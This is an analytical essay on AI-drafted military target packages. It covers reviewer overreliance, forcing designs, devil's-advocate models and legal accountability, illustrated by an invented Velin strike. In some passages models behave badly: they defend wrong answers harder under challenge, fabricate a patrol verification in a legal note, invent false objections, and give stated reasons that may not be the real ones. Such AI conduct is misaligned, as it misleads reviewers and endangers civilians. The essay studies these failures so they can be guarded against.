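Adding a motive also makes an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman told two groups of students about a businessman under police investigation and asked them to rank what the police might conclude by likelihood. One group ranked "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" higher than the other group ranked killing an employee with no motive given, even though the second description covers killings for any reason.

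The three linked claims about the launcher at Velin have the same weakness. Suppose this time that each has an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are:

| Sentence | Chance that it is true, given the earlier ones | Chance that everything so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is a rocket launcher. | 80% | 80% |
| It belongs to the 3rd Battery. | 80% | 64% |
| The battery will fire on the crossing before noon. | 80% | 51% |

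Each added sentence makes the paragraph more convincing, first by supplying an owner and then a purpose, but it also lowers the chance that the whole paragraph is true. If each sentence independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 51% for three sentences and 33% for five.

Whether this matters depends on the decision. If the rules allow a strike on any launcher, only the first sentence has to be true, and the relevant figure is still 80%. If the third sentence is the reason for striking at 09:00 without waiting for another photograph, the relevant figure is 51%.

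Some psychologists think these experiments understate how well people reason about probability. Participants may read "probable" in an ordinary conversational sense, and the error becomes much rarer when the question is about frequencies. An easy improvement would be for software to print "in about 51 of 100 files like this one, all three statements would be true" below the paragraph, if somebody had measured the three probabilities.

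### What readers take "likely" to mean

An assistant could express doubt in words instead, but readers disagree about what the words mean. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to write it, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but learned that a State Department official had taken it to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

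Readers can misinterpret probability terms even when the terms have official definitions. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested sentences from the United Nations' climate reports, which define "very likely" as a probability above 90%. Many readers took the phrase to mean a much lower probability. Printing the numerical range next to the words brought readers' interpretations closer to the definition.

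Even readers who know the official scale can be left with a wide range of probabilities when several claims must all be true. If each of the three sentences about Velin is "likely" as Directive 203 defines it (55% to 80%), the chance that all three are true could be from 17% to 51%.

Numbers avoid this ambiguity but can look more exact than they are. Suppose a detector has a score of 0.82 because 41 of the 50 objects it labelled as launchers in testing were launchers. The true rate could plausibly be between about 69% and 90%, and it could be even lower in a region where farmers use crane lorries that weren't in the test images. An officer who chooses a target scoring 0.82 over one scoring 0.79 is probably responding to noise.

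Language models pose a further difficulty because they must estimate how uncertain their own answers are. Steyvers and colleagues found a benefit from matching phrases of doubt to the model's internal probability, which is a reason to show that probability in some form. But their experiment varied the wording and didn't display percentages, so it can't show whether a number would have worked better than a phrase.

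### Putting the formats together

A paragraph can omit a doubt or a contrary report without leaving a visible gap, whereas a missing value on a track display leaves an empty field. This helps only if the display has a field for that value. The Vincennes' large screens had no field for altitude, so they gave no sign that it was missing.

Combining the formats has produced encouraging but modest results so far. The TADMUS panels improved on the standard naval display, and readers of climate information did better with words and numbers together than with words alone. But when Bansal and colleagues added reasons to a confidence score, they found no significant improvement. Unlike those reasons, the TADMUS panels listed evidence against the assessment as well as for it, which may matter more than the choice between text and symbols.

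Neither TADMUS nor the experiments with language models compared the two formats on targeting. To do so, researchers would have to give matched groups of trained reviewers the same targets, show one group a track display and the other a paragraph, and count how many wrong targets each group approved. The evidence for using either format in a targeting system therefore comes from studies of ship defence, jury verdicts and quiz questions.

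A good test would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 55% in the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers approve, researchers would need about 170 judgments of wrong recommendations for each format. If the tool were right nine times out of ten, this would take 1,700 judgments per format, or about 280 hours of reviewing at ten minutes each. Researchers could save most of that time by making half the recommendations wrong, but reviewers might then become more suspicious than they would be at work.

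Both groups would also need the same facts. If only the paragraph includes the fact that the sole witness was a lorry driver, the group reading it could do better entirely because of that extra information. A short note attached to the launcher symbol on the display might have worked just as well.

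## Trials of designs that make reviewers think before they accept

A designer can also change what the reviewer must do before acting on a paragraph or symbol, without changing the paragraph or symbol itself. For example, the software might withhold its recommendation until the reviewer has typed an answer. Psychologists use the term cognitive forcing for interface designs that make people reason for themselves before or while they see advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where checklists and compulsory pauses interrupt doctors who have settled on a diagnosis too soon. Most of the trials use volunteers, students or clinicians, and nobody seems to have published one with targeting or intelligence staff.

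### Answer first, wait, or ask

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated program recommended an answer and gave reasons, but it was wrong about a quarter of the meals. In one design, people answered on their own, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the recommendation. In the third, it appeared only if they clicked a button.

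| | No program | Advice and reasons shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the program was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the program when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. They reduced the harm from bad advice, but people with no program still did far better on meals where the program was wrong. Forcing also seems to have lowered accuracy when the program was right. The averages imply that people then picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. With a program that is right nine times out of ten, forcing would therefore lower average accuracy from about 66% to 63%, though people would still catch more of the program's mistakes.

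People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their overreliance, so an armed force that chose its interface by user preference could easily reject the most effective one. But the differences in average ratings were small. Trust averaged 3.7 out of 5 with forcing designs and 3.9 without them, which was not a significant difference. Staff might therefore tolerate such a design if a commander insisted on it, but they might not when in a hurry, since officials bypassed the warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike.

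The benefits also varied with how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking, which Buçinca and colleagues measured. Both those who enjoyed it and those who didn't became better at spotting the right ingredient when the program was wrong. But only those who enjoyed it became significantly better at the whole task, which included finding the best replacement. Their success rate rose from 2% to 11%, while the others' rose from 3% to 6%. Similarly, someone reviewing a target file who doesn't enjoy effortful thinking might notice that the vehicle isn't a launcher but not work out what it is.

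Advice can still sway experts who record their own judgment first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave an estimate and then saw a program's. On average they moved about halfway towards the program's estimate, and time pressure appeared to increase its influence. Moving halfway is sensible if the program is usually right. But participants in the simulated missile strikes also answered first, and most of them still deferred to a robot whose opinion was random.

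*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments on optional advice that used six obscure questions about films, chosen because a language model was likely to invent the answers. People could consult the model or ignore it, but merely having it available made them less willing to say that they didn't know. Offering advice on demand may therefore do harm in target review, where "We don't know what this vehicle is" is often the most useful thing a reviewer can write.

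### Evidence or questions in place of a verdict

If the design withheld the recommendation, a reviewer who opened the Velin file would see the photograph, the detector's score and report 417, but no sentence proposing a strike. The experiment by Si and colleagues gives some support for this design. When ChatGPT was wrong about a claim, people who had only the source paragraphs did better than people who read its explanations.

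Holding back part of an argument can also hide its flaw. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people followed fewer wrong answers when they saw part of a program's solution than when they saw none of it, and fewer still when they saw all of it.

Software can instead turn its assessment into a question, such as "If this is a launcher, why has nobody detected radio signals from its unit?" In another experiment that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, questions improved people's judgment more than explanations did.

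The kind of question reviewers must answer can affect how much they over-rely on a model. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which a model produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify hidden assumptions in the plan, another had to work out what would happen if one step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance most and didn't increase mental effort, but participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. Doing both exercises may have been no better or even worse.

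An agent's plan contains many assumptions that a reviewer could find. In the Velin example, the agent assumed that "threatens" meant any launcher within range today. An officer who had to list the plan's assumptions might have noticed this before the agent sent out its only drone.

### Reasons in writing

In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students on a data science course wrote a short proposal and received eight suggestions from a model for improving it, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited a theory with fictitious references. All 129 students in the main comparison accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and about half also had to write a brief reason each time.

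Students who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for students who did not. They also accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81%, but that difference could be due to chance. This is close to what a target reviewer needs, because acceptance of flawed suggestions fell without a clear change in acceptance of sound ones.

The students often gave poor reasons. They accepted flawed suggestions with remarks such as "stronger evidence" or "worth adding", and some rejected all four flawed ones with the same remark, "Not really necessary". An armed force could not treat such remarks as proof of careful review, even if writing them had helped.

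Requiring written reasons also took time. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions was about 297 seconds with written reasons and 121 seconds without, or about 37 and 15 seconds per decision. At 37 seconds each, reviewing the 40 factual statements in a target package would take about 25 minutes.

Other trials of forcing have failed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example by favouring a brand. Without help, people followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either other figure. With about 30 people in each group, the trial can't show that the writing step made the warning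 less effective, but it gives no reason to add one.

The same paper cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. None of the three forcing designs in the study reduced the bias from a program's recommendations. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give to language models, cites work suggesting that forcing can even increase deference to machines, and mentions physicians who tire of alerts.

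The record may be mixed because writing helps when people have something definite to compare a suggestion with. Tao's students had their own proposals. Somebody judging a stranger's risk of violence has no such reference, and neither does a reviewer asked to justify a claim about who works at a depot they have never seen. Plain warnings take less effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found across three experiments with medical tasks that warnings reduced people's tendency to pick up a program's bias.

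### A second model that objects

A reviewer can challenge the model that wrote the draft, but it may respond with more arguments for what it wrote. MIT Sloan reports a study of 72 management consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers to a business problem. The harder they pushed, the more intensely the model's replies defended its answers. This is a reason to use a separate model to raise objections.

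*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 350 people in 120 small groups. Each person predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years, saw a program's prediction, and then discussed the case in a group chat. In most groups, GPT-3.5 joined the chat as a devil's advocate, instructed to argue against either the program's prediction or the majority's view. In some groups it asked three critical questions at the start, and in others it replied throughout the discussion.

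Of the four versions, only the one that opposed the program and kept replying significantly improved decisions. The improvement was equivalent to about seven percentage points of accuracy at most. It only just passed the usual test of significance (p = 0.047), and when four ineffective designs are tested, there is nearly a one in five chance that at least one will pass. None of the versions significantly reduced how often groups followed the program when it was wrong, and reducing this is the main reason to want a devil's advocate in targeting.

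Groups with the successful version also felt least successful and gave their teammates poor ratings. Some participants mocked the model when it repeated itself, including one who wrote "Let the devil dance by its own".

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a trial with a newer model found a larger effect. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a hiring decision in which each member had facts the others lacked. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when members agreed too quickly. It was not told which candidate was best. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of groups without it.

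The design can't show how much of this came from the objections. The score also required a unanimous vote, and groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to agree on somebody, right or wrong. A tool could help a targeting team agree without making it more careful. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a larger trial of a similar task, with 1,475 people in 281 groups. GPT-4o drew out more information but did not significantly change the final decision, and neither did a human facilitator.

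Scattered knowledge is nevertheless a problem in targeting. At Minab, an analyst had recorded the change to the building in a tool that wasn't linked to the target database. Using a model to prompt everyone on a review for other information about the building might be more useful than using it to argue against the strike, provided the right analyst was in the chat.

### Sincere dissent and red teams

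Armed forces already assign people to disagree, such as red teams, which attack a plan or argue the enemy's case. Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's advocate office after it failed to foresee the 1973 war, and the office still existed when Hamas surprised the country in October 2023. One failure doesn't prove the office useless, since nobody counts the mistakes such an office prevents.

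Studies that Chiang and colleagues cite found that dissent was most powerful when it came from people who believed what they were arguing, which suggests that assigned dissent is weaker. Colleagues can discount an officer who disagrees only because the role requires it. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) cites research showing that playing devil's advocate can also threaten a person's acceptance by the group.

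A model has no career to protect, so it can object to a general's preferred target as readily as to a captain's. In that paper's experiment on groups with unequal power, one junior member felt less isolated when a model also objected, saying "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another thought the extra effort was pointless if the outcome stayed the same. A model's objections still lack sincere conviction, and everyone in the room knows they were made on instruction.

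A human red team can also do things a model in a chat window can't, such as telephone the analyst who wrote the file or refuse to sign. But it would struggle to review 300 targets a day. It makes sense to have a model raise objections to every file and reserve the human red team for the targets with the most civilians nearby.

### When both models trust the same record

A reviewer's objections are most useful when the reviewer makes different mistakes from the author. Two models may share training data, and if they also search the same database, neither will flag a record that wrongly marks a school as military. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* likewise argues that in hospitals, a doctor and a model usually work from the same incomplete data and assumptions, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

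The effect can be large. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A second model objects to 10% of the right ones and to 70% of the wrong ones whose errors it can detect. In the right-hand column, 60 of the 100 errors come from a record that both models treat as correct, so the second model never objects to those.

| | No shared errors | 60 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to wrong recommendations | 70 | 28 |
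| Objections to right recommendations | 90 | 90 |
| Chance that a recommendation is wrong if the model objects | 44% | 24% |
| Chance that it is wrong if the model doesn't object | 3.6% | 8.2% |

With shared errors, a recommendation that draws no objection still has nearly the original 10% risk of being wrong. A reviewer who treated the lack of an objection as a second opinion would be badly misled. A devil's advocate ordered to oppose every recommendation doesn't provide even this weak signal, because it also objects to the 900 correct ones.

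A model acting as devil's advocate can also raise fluent but false objections. At Velin, it might invent visits to the depot by crane lorries every Tuesday, giving the reviewer a false reason for doubt. In the conspiracy theory experiments, models shifted people's beliefs towards false claims about as well as towards true ones. A devil's advocate could therefore talk a reviewer out of a correct identification, leaving a real launcher free to fire.

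Designers could reduce both problems by choosing a second model from another company, having it search sources that the first did not use, and requiring a citation for every objection. They should also give the second model the evidence before showing it the first model's ranking. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores compromise a judging model's independence, much as advice compromises a pathologist's.

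### Planted mistakes

Airports project images of guns and knives into X-ray pictures of real luggage to check that screeners notice them. Targeting software could test reviewers in a similar way, with ordinary-looking packages that cite invented reports. If a reviewer approved one, a message would explain that the report does not exist. The software would have to block these packages from every system that could act on them, because a test package that got through could kill somebody.

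A medical experiment shows that such tests can reveal drops in accuracy that a supervisor would not see from approval figures alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

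It takes a long time to estimate one reviewer's miss rate. If one file in 50 is a test and a reviewer handles 48 files a day, they will see about one test a day. A reviewer who misses four of the first 20 tests might have a true miss rate anywhere from 6% to 44%. In those 20 or so days, thirty reviewers would see about 600 tests in total, enough to estimate their overall miss rate to within about three percentage points. Tests would also give reviewers prompt feedback, which real strikes seldom do.

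Reviewers may learn to look only for the kinds of mistakes that designers plant. Designers can easily insert a nonexistent report number, but it is much harder to fake an outdated record that agrees with every connected database. So the best test files would be old cases whose errors were discovered later.

### Two thousand targets in 96 hours

American forces reportedly struck 2,000 targets in the first four days of the Iran war, an average of one every 2.9 minutes. That rate is for a whole command, whose staff work in parallel, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent on each file or whether reviewers had time for these designs.

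A ten-minute independent review of every target would take about 333 staff hours. The table shows how many people that requires if each spends eight hours a day reviewing.

| Review of 2,000 targets | Staff hours | Reviewers needed over four days |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes, one reviewer per target | 333 | about 10 |
| Ten minutes, two reviewers per target | 667 | about 21 |
| 25 minutes, with a written reason for each of 40 statements | 833 | about 26 |

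The opening day would be harder, since half of the targets came in the first 24 hours. Reviewing them at ten minutes per target would take about 21 reviewers. A large command could find that many people, but they would need training and access to the original reports. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had one member when the war began.

Reviewers could also do much of the work before a war, because many fixed sites are on target lists for years. If 1,600 of the 2,000 were such sites, two people could review them in about 17 working days. Somebody would still have to check each site for changes shortly before the strike, which would take another 53 hours at two minutes per site.

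Targets that appear during the fighting are more difficult. The other 400 would need only 67 hours of review, but they wouldn't arrive evenly. If 20 appeared in one hour, the command would need at least four reviewers on duty to keep up. If a launcher will drive away in five minutes, there is no time for a ten-minute review, however many reviewers are on duty. In that case, a forcing design could at most require the reviewer to answer one question before seeing the recommendation, such as "Who has seen this vehicle?"

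If 20 of the 2,000 files were wrong and the ten-minute review caught half of them, preventing each mistake would take about 33 staff hours. The review would also delay some sound targets, 99 of them at a rate of 5%, but most of the fixed sites among those would still be there the next day.

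## Legal and doctrinal analysis of who answers for a machine-drafted target package

A reviewer who has to type a reason leaves some evidence of having thought about the target. When a model drafts the reasons and the reviewer only approves them, the file looks much the same but lacks that evidence. If the strike then kills civilians, investigators have to work out who is responsible for reasons that nobody on the staff wrote.

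### Who writes and who signs

Specialists draft the parts of an American target package, and the commander who approves it writes almost none of it. A language model can now draft any of those parts.

| Part of the package | Who usually writes it | What can change when a model drafts it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence narrative | An analyst, whose name and contact details go in the folder | The named analyst may have edited the text without composing it |
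| Estimate of civilian harm | Specialists, using population data and blast simulations | The model may supply a fact, such as who is on site, that the simulation takes as given |
| Legal notes | A military lawyer | The lawyer may approve a conclusion without working through the reasons |

American commands generally refer strikes with higher expected civilian deaths to more senior commanders. If a model wrongly writes "no workers remain on site", it can therefore leave the decision with a more junior officer.

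When one person signs off on part of a target package, the others involved still have a duty to check it. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab school strike, explains that the Defense Intelligence Agency helps verify targets but isn't solely responsible for doing so. Targeting officers, military lawyers and the approving commander at Central Command share that duty.

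### Reports of models assessing legality

In the Iran campaign, the Pentagon was reportedly using AI even to evaluate whether its targeting was legal, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026). No official appears to have confirmed this. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that Admiral Cooper of Central Command confirmed only that forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". Schogol's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (2026) confirmed that the sworn statement about Grok and 2,000 targets is authentic, but that statement is about speed and scale.

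The reported use could be anything from a clerical check to a legal opinion. Software might compare coordinates with a no-strike list, which is a task with a right answer. A model might also draft a paragraph for a lawyer to correct, or be used to decide whether the expected civilian deaths are excessive. That decision requires weighing lives against military advantage, and the law provides no formula for doing so.

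### What the law requires of commanders, lawyers and states

Courts judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time. In 1948 a tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of one charge on this basis. He had devastated a Norwegian province in the mistaken belief that Soviet troops were about to advance. The rule doesn't settle whether "available" means only the summary on the screen or also the reports it links to. A commander who had a working link to a report and an hour to spare would have a poor excuse for not opening it.

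Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but Just Security's Minab analysis describes this duty as binding custom. Feasibility depends on the time and resources available. Software that can compare an old record with recent imagery in seconds makes more checking feasible, so armed forces that have it may have to meet a higher standard.

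The protocol also requires attackers who are in doubt to presume that a normally civilian object, such as a school, is not in military use. A grain depot would normally qualify too. If an assistant drops "possibly" from a patrol report about the depot, it removes the doubt that requires attackers to make this presumption.

Military lawyers advise and the commander decides, but legal review helps little if the lawyer relies on the same faulty record. Just Security notes that a review based on the outdated classification of the Minab school would not have exposed the error.

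To prove a war crime, prosecutors must show more than a mistake. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, punishes "intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects" and generally requires intent and knowledge. Some judges have accepted less. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the case of Stanislav Galić, that recklessness, but not negligence, could be enough for a wilful attack on civilians.

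State responsibility doesn't depend on finding a guilty individual. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, a state is responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces, whether a person or a machine wrote the target file. Enforcement is less certain. In 1996, eight years after the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting legal liability.

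### A signature on text that nobody composed

In the invented Velin case, suppose the vehicle is a crane lorry and the officers finish the target package like this:

1. The assistant drafts the narrative: "Multiple sources confirm rocket troops at the depot. No workers remain on site." An analyst corrects the village's spelling and enters their own name as the developer.
2. A weapons specialist copies the figure of zero workers into the blast simulation, which then predicts no civilian deaths.
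3. The assistant drafts the legal note: "The depot is a military objective. Staff have taken all feasible precautions, including verification by a ground patrol." A lawyer fixes a reference to the rules of engagement and initials the note.
4. The commander reads a half-page summary, sees three names and signs.

The patrol never saw the vehicle, so the verification did not take place, but nobody deliberately claimed that it had. The model produced the kind of phrase that legal notes usually contain, and the commander's signature now certifies a check that nobody made.

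| Person | What they knew | What they assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Report 417 came from a lorry driver who said "possibly" | The lawyer would write the legal note independently |
| Weapons specialist | The simulation used a figure of zero workers | The analyst had confirmed it |
| Lawyer | The note mentioned a patrol | The patrol had seen a launcher |
| Commander | Three people had put their names to the file | Each had written their own part |

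A criminal court would normally examine what each person knew and would not combine the four people's knowledge into one guilty mind. None of them meant to attack civilians. But an investigator could easily find carelessness, because the analyst had read report 417 and let "confirm" stand, and the lawyer could have opened the report in a minute.

Human staff can produce the same false sentence by pasting a paragraph from last week's file, but an investigator can then ask the officer who pasted it why they did so. Asking the model for its reasons would settle little, because the reasons it states may not be the real ones. A pasted paragraph is also likely to be generic, whereas the model's mention of a ground patrol makes it look as if somebody had studied this particular case.

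### Whether responsibility goes missing

Many officers and lawyers see no gap in responsibility. Commanders have always signed the work of staffs too large to supervise sentence by sentence, and they answer for it because they chose to rely on it. Just Security's review of the bills before Congress states that command, state and individual criminal responsibility continue to apply whether or not AI is used. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Schogol that AI may support the kill chain but should not control it, and that the standard that matters is "appropriate human judgment". This position also gives officers a strong reason to read the file, since they can't blame the model.

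Blaming an officer for a mistake in a machine-drafted target package is harder to defend as fair when the officer had no real chance of finding it. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, imagines a commander who has 90 seconds to decide on a recommendation from an ally's model with a confidence score of 0.94, and a legal officer who has 30 seconds. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled a "moral crumple zone".

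Some commander is always legally responsible for a strike, but that commander may not have been at fault, and punishment usually requires fault. After the strike at Velin, the analyst and the lawyer would probably be reprimanded, although they have the least power to prevent the next error. The people who connected the assistant to unvetted websites, or who gave lawyers 30 seconds per target, might never have to explain their decisions.

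The best argument for extending responsibility to developers and the officials who buy their products is that they choose the databases, decide whether a detector's score appears beside the text, and may know the error rates. A design fault also recurs in every file the system drafts.

After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, relatives of the passengers sued the US government and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a US federal appeals court rejected the claims because they arose from combat. Outside combat, a contractor that followed government-approved specifications can often escape liability for a design defect, but only if it disclosed the dangers it knew about.

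The government has also been taking control away from suppliers. Its AI contracts must now allow "any lawful use". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A company that can't restrict how an armed force uses its model has a good argument that it shouldn't answer for that use. Its lack of control doesn't excuse hiding a known fault, though, and the buyers become more responsible because they demanded that control.

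### Minab as a test case

Just Security's Minab analysis finds that the attack violated the principle of distinction on its face because the school was a civilian building. The United States considers a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is military to be sufficient, so the central issue is whether it was reasonable to rely on a record that was years out of date. Failing to verify a fixed site whose change of use was visible in satellite images would separately violate the duty to take precautions.

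According to the analysis, a war crimes conviction is unlikely because nobody in the targeting chain appears to have known that the building was a school. The analysis suggests that a more realistic charge is dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Prosecutors would have to prove that somebody had a duty to check, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it, but not that anyone intended to hit a school. Article 92 covers only uniformed personnel, according to the analysis, so it would not apply to a civilian analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency or an engineer at Palantir.

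That analysis appears to predate CNN's July report that officials had bypassed alerts about old intelligence. If the report is right, the alerts strengthen the case for dereliction, because the officials knew the intelligence needed checking. They are much weaker evidence of intent, because an official could know that a record was old without knowing that the building was a school. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe there was a war crime, which is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply.

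Palantir told Bloomberg that it is responsible neither for the underlying data nor for identifying deficiencies in it. The first claim is strong because a government agency kept the record. The second depends on what the contract required and what users had been told. Just Security warns that a tool like Maven may have "laundered" the old classification by passing it on with an appearance of analytical confidence. A supplier could bear some blame for that appearance even if it didn't create the error.

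The second claim will also be harder to repeat, because since the strike Palantir has helped add functions to Maven that flag inconsistent intelligence. The next contract should specify which errors these functions are meant to find, how many they found in testing, and who must act on an alert. Without those terms, another failure would lead to the same argument.

The response to the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly caused by an outdated map, suggests what accountability to expect. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and the United States paid compensation. The United States has not accepted responsibility for Minab. Stewart and Ali report that President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." In July more than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified account and a plan to prevent a repetition. The Pentagon's rules require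 an investigation when an allegation is credible, but there has been no public investigation.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, whose current version took effect in January 2023. It requires designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever a weapon system is used. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that the directive covers only weapon systems. On an ordinary reading, the directive therefore does not cover an assistant that drafts target packages, even if a commander orders a strike because of what the assistant wrote.

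Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that the Pentagon's January AI memo "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement. The memo does not seem to have cancelled the directive behind that requirement, since Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) still treated the requirement as established policy that summer.

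On 5 June the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The order's passage on accountability makes commanders answerable for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties, not for errors in target packages.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems", and which staff were working on the risk to civilians. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes the more direct remedy of treating the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right.

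### The bills and the September hearing

The U.S. House and Senate have each drafted rules in their versions of the annual defence bill. Senator Adam Schiff's separate proposal, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), is more specific about who is accountable.

| Proposal | Would it cover a drafting assistant? | Who answers | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO Act | Only as part of a weapon system | A designated commander for each engagement or class of engagements | Target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions |
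| Senate defence bill | Probably, since it covers military AI used in targeting | A clear human chain of command | Target selection data and logic, plus a repository of failures |
| House defence bill | Yes, through a revised directive | Left to the Pentagon to define | Auditability and traceability, with details left to the Pentagon |

The House wording is the clearest on scope because it names systems used for operational planning, target development and weaponeering. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". But the wording lets the department it is meant to regulate decide most of the substance.

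The HALO Act would hold the designated commander accountable however much AI contributed to choosing the target. It defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer with authority over the system, possibly a general who never saw the Velin file. This would stop senior officers from passing all the blame down to a captain, but the officer held accountable would know even less about the depot than the captain did. The act would also require software to show operators the quality of its data in near-real time, which would have been valuable at Minab.

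None of this seems to be law yet. The House and Senate must negotiate a joint version of the defence bill, which typically comes to a vote in December or January, according to Just Security. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2 November 2026) lists what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

On 16 September, five witnesses, including specialists from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, testified to members of the House at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). They warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The commission can't write legislation, and none of the witnesses was a serving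 official or supplier who could have explained how approval works in practice.

### Allied guidance

America's allies use similar phrases. The Cove compares "appropriate human oversight", from a British Ministry of Defence publication of November 2024, with NATO's principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply". Neither phrase specifies how much of a machine-written file a commander must check. Australia adopted a defence AI policy in March 2026, but The Cove finds no published Australian standard for judging a commander who acts on an AI-written recommendation.

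In a coalition, an Australian officer may receive a target package from an American model designed with American rules in mind, but the officer answers to Australian law. In the article's scenario, the commander has to ask over the radio whose standard applies.

The Cove offers five questions for the legal officer to work through aloud, including whether the target is lawful on evidence held independently of the AI. At Velin, an honest answer to that question would have stopped the strike, because the only human witness was a driver who said "possibly". However, an officer with 30 seconds to answer all five would have only six seconds for each.

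### What a useful record would contain

The bills before Congress give little guidance on what staff must keep in order to reconstruct a decision, as Just Security points out. "Decision logic" is an especially unhelpful term for a language model, since a supplier could claim to have recorded it by saving the model's own explanation. For the Velin file, they would need:

- the requests and the documents that the search returned;
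- the model's name, version and settings;
- the first draft, and every later change with the name of the person who made it;
- the version the commander saw, with machine-written passages marked.

With these records, an investigator could see within minutes that the model had added the ground patrol's verification and that the lawyer had left it in. The Cove also proposes a record after each AI-derived strike that lists the model, its confidence and the checks staff made.

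Storage is no obstacle. If the text for one package is 100,000 tokens long, it takes up about 0.4 megabytes. At 300 targets a day, that is 120 megabytes a day, or about 44 gigabytes a year, not counting images.

Marking machine-written passages also takes little effort, but the marks will stop being useful if nearly every passage has one. They are also easy to evade, since changing one word could make a model's paragraph count as human-written. Keeping a record of the edits avoids this problem, because an investigator can see, for example, that a lawyer changed only one reference.

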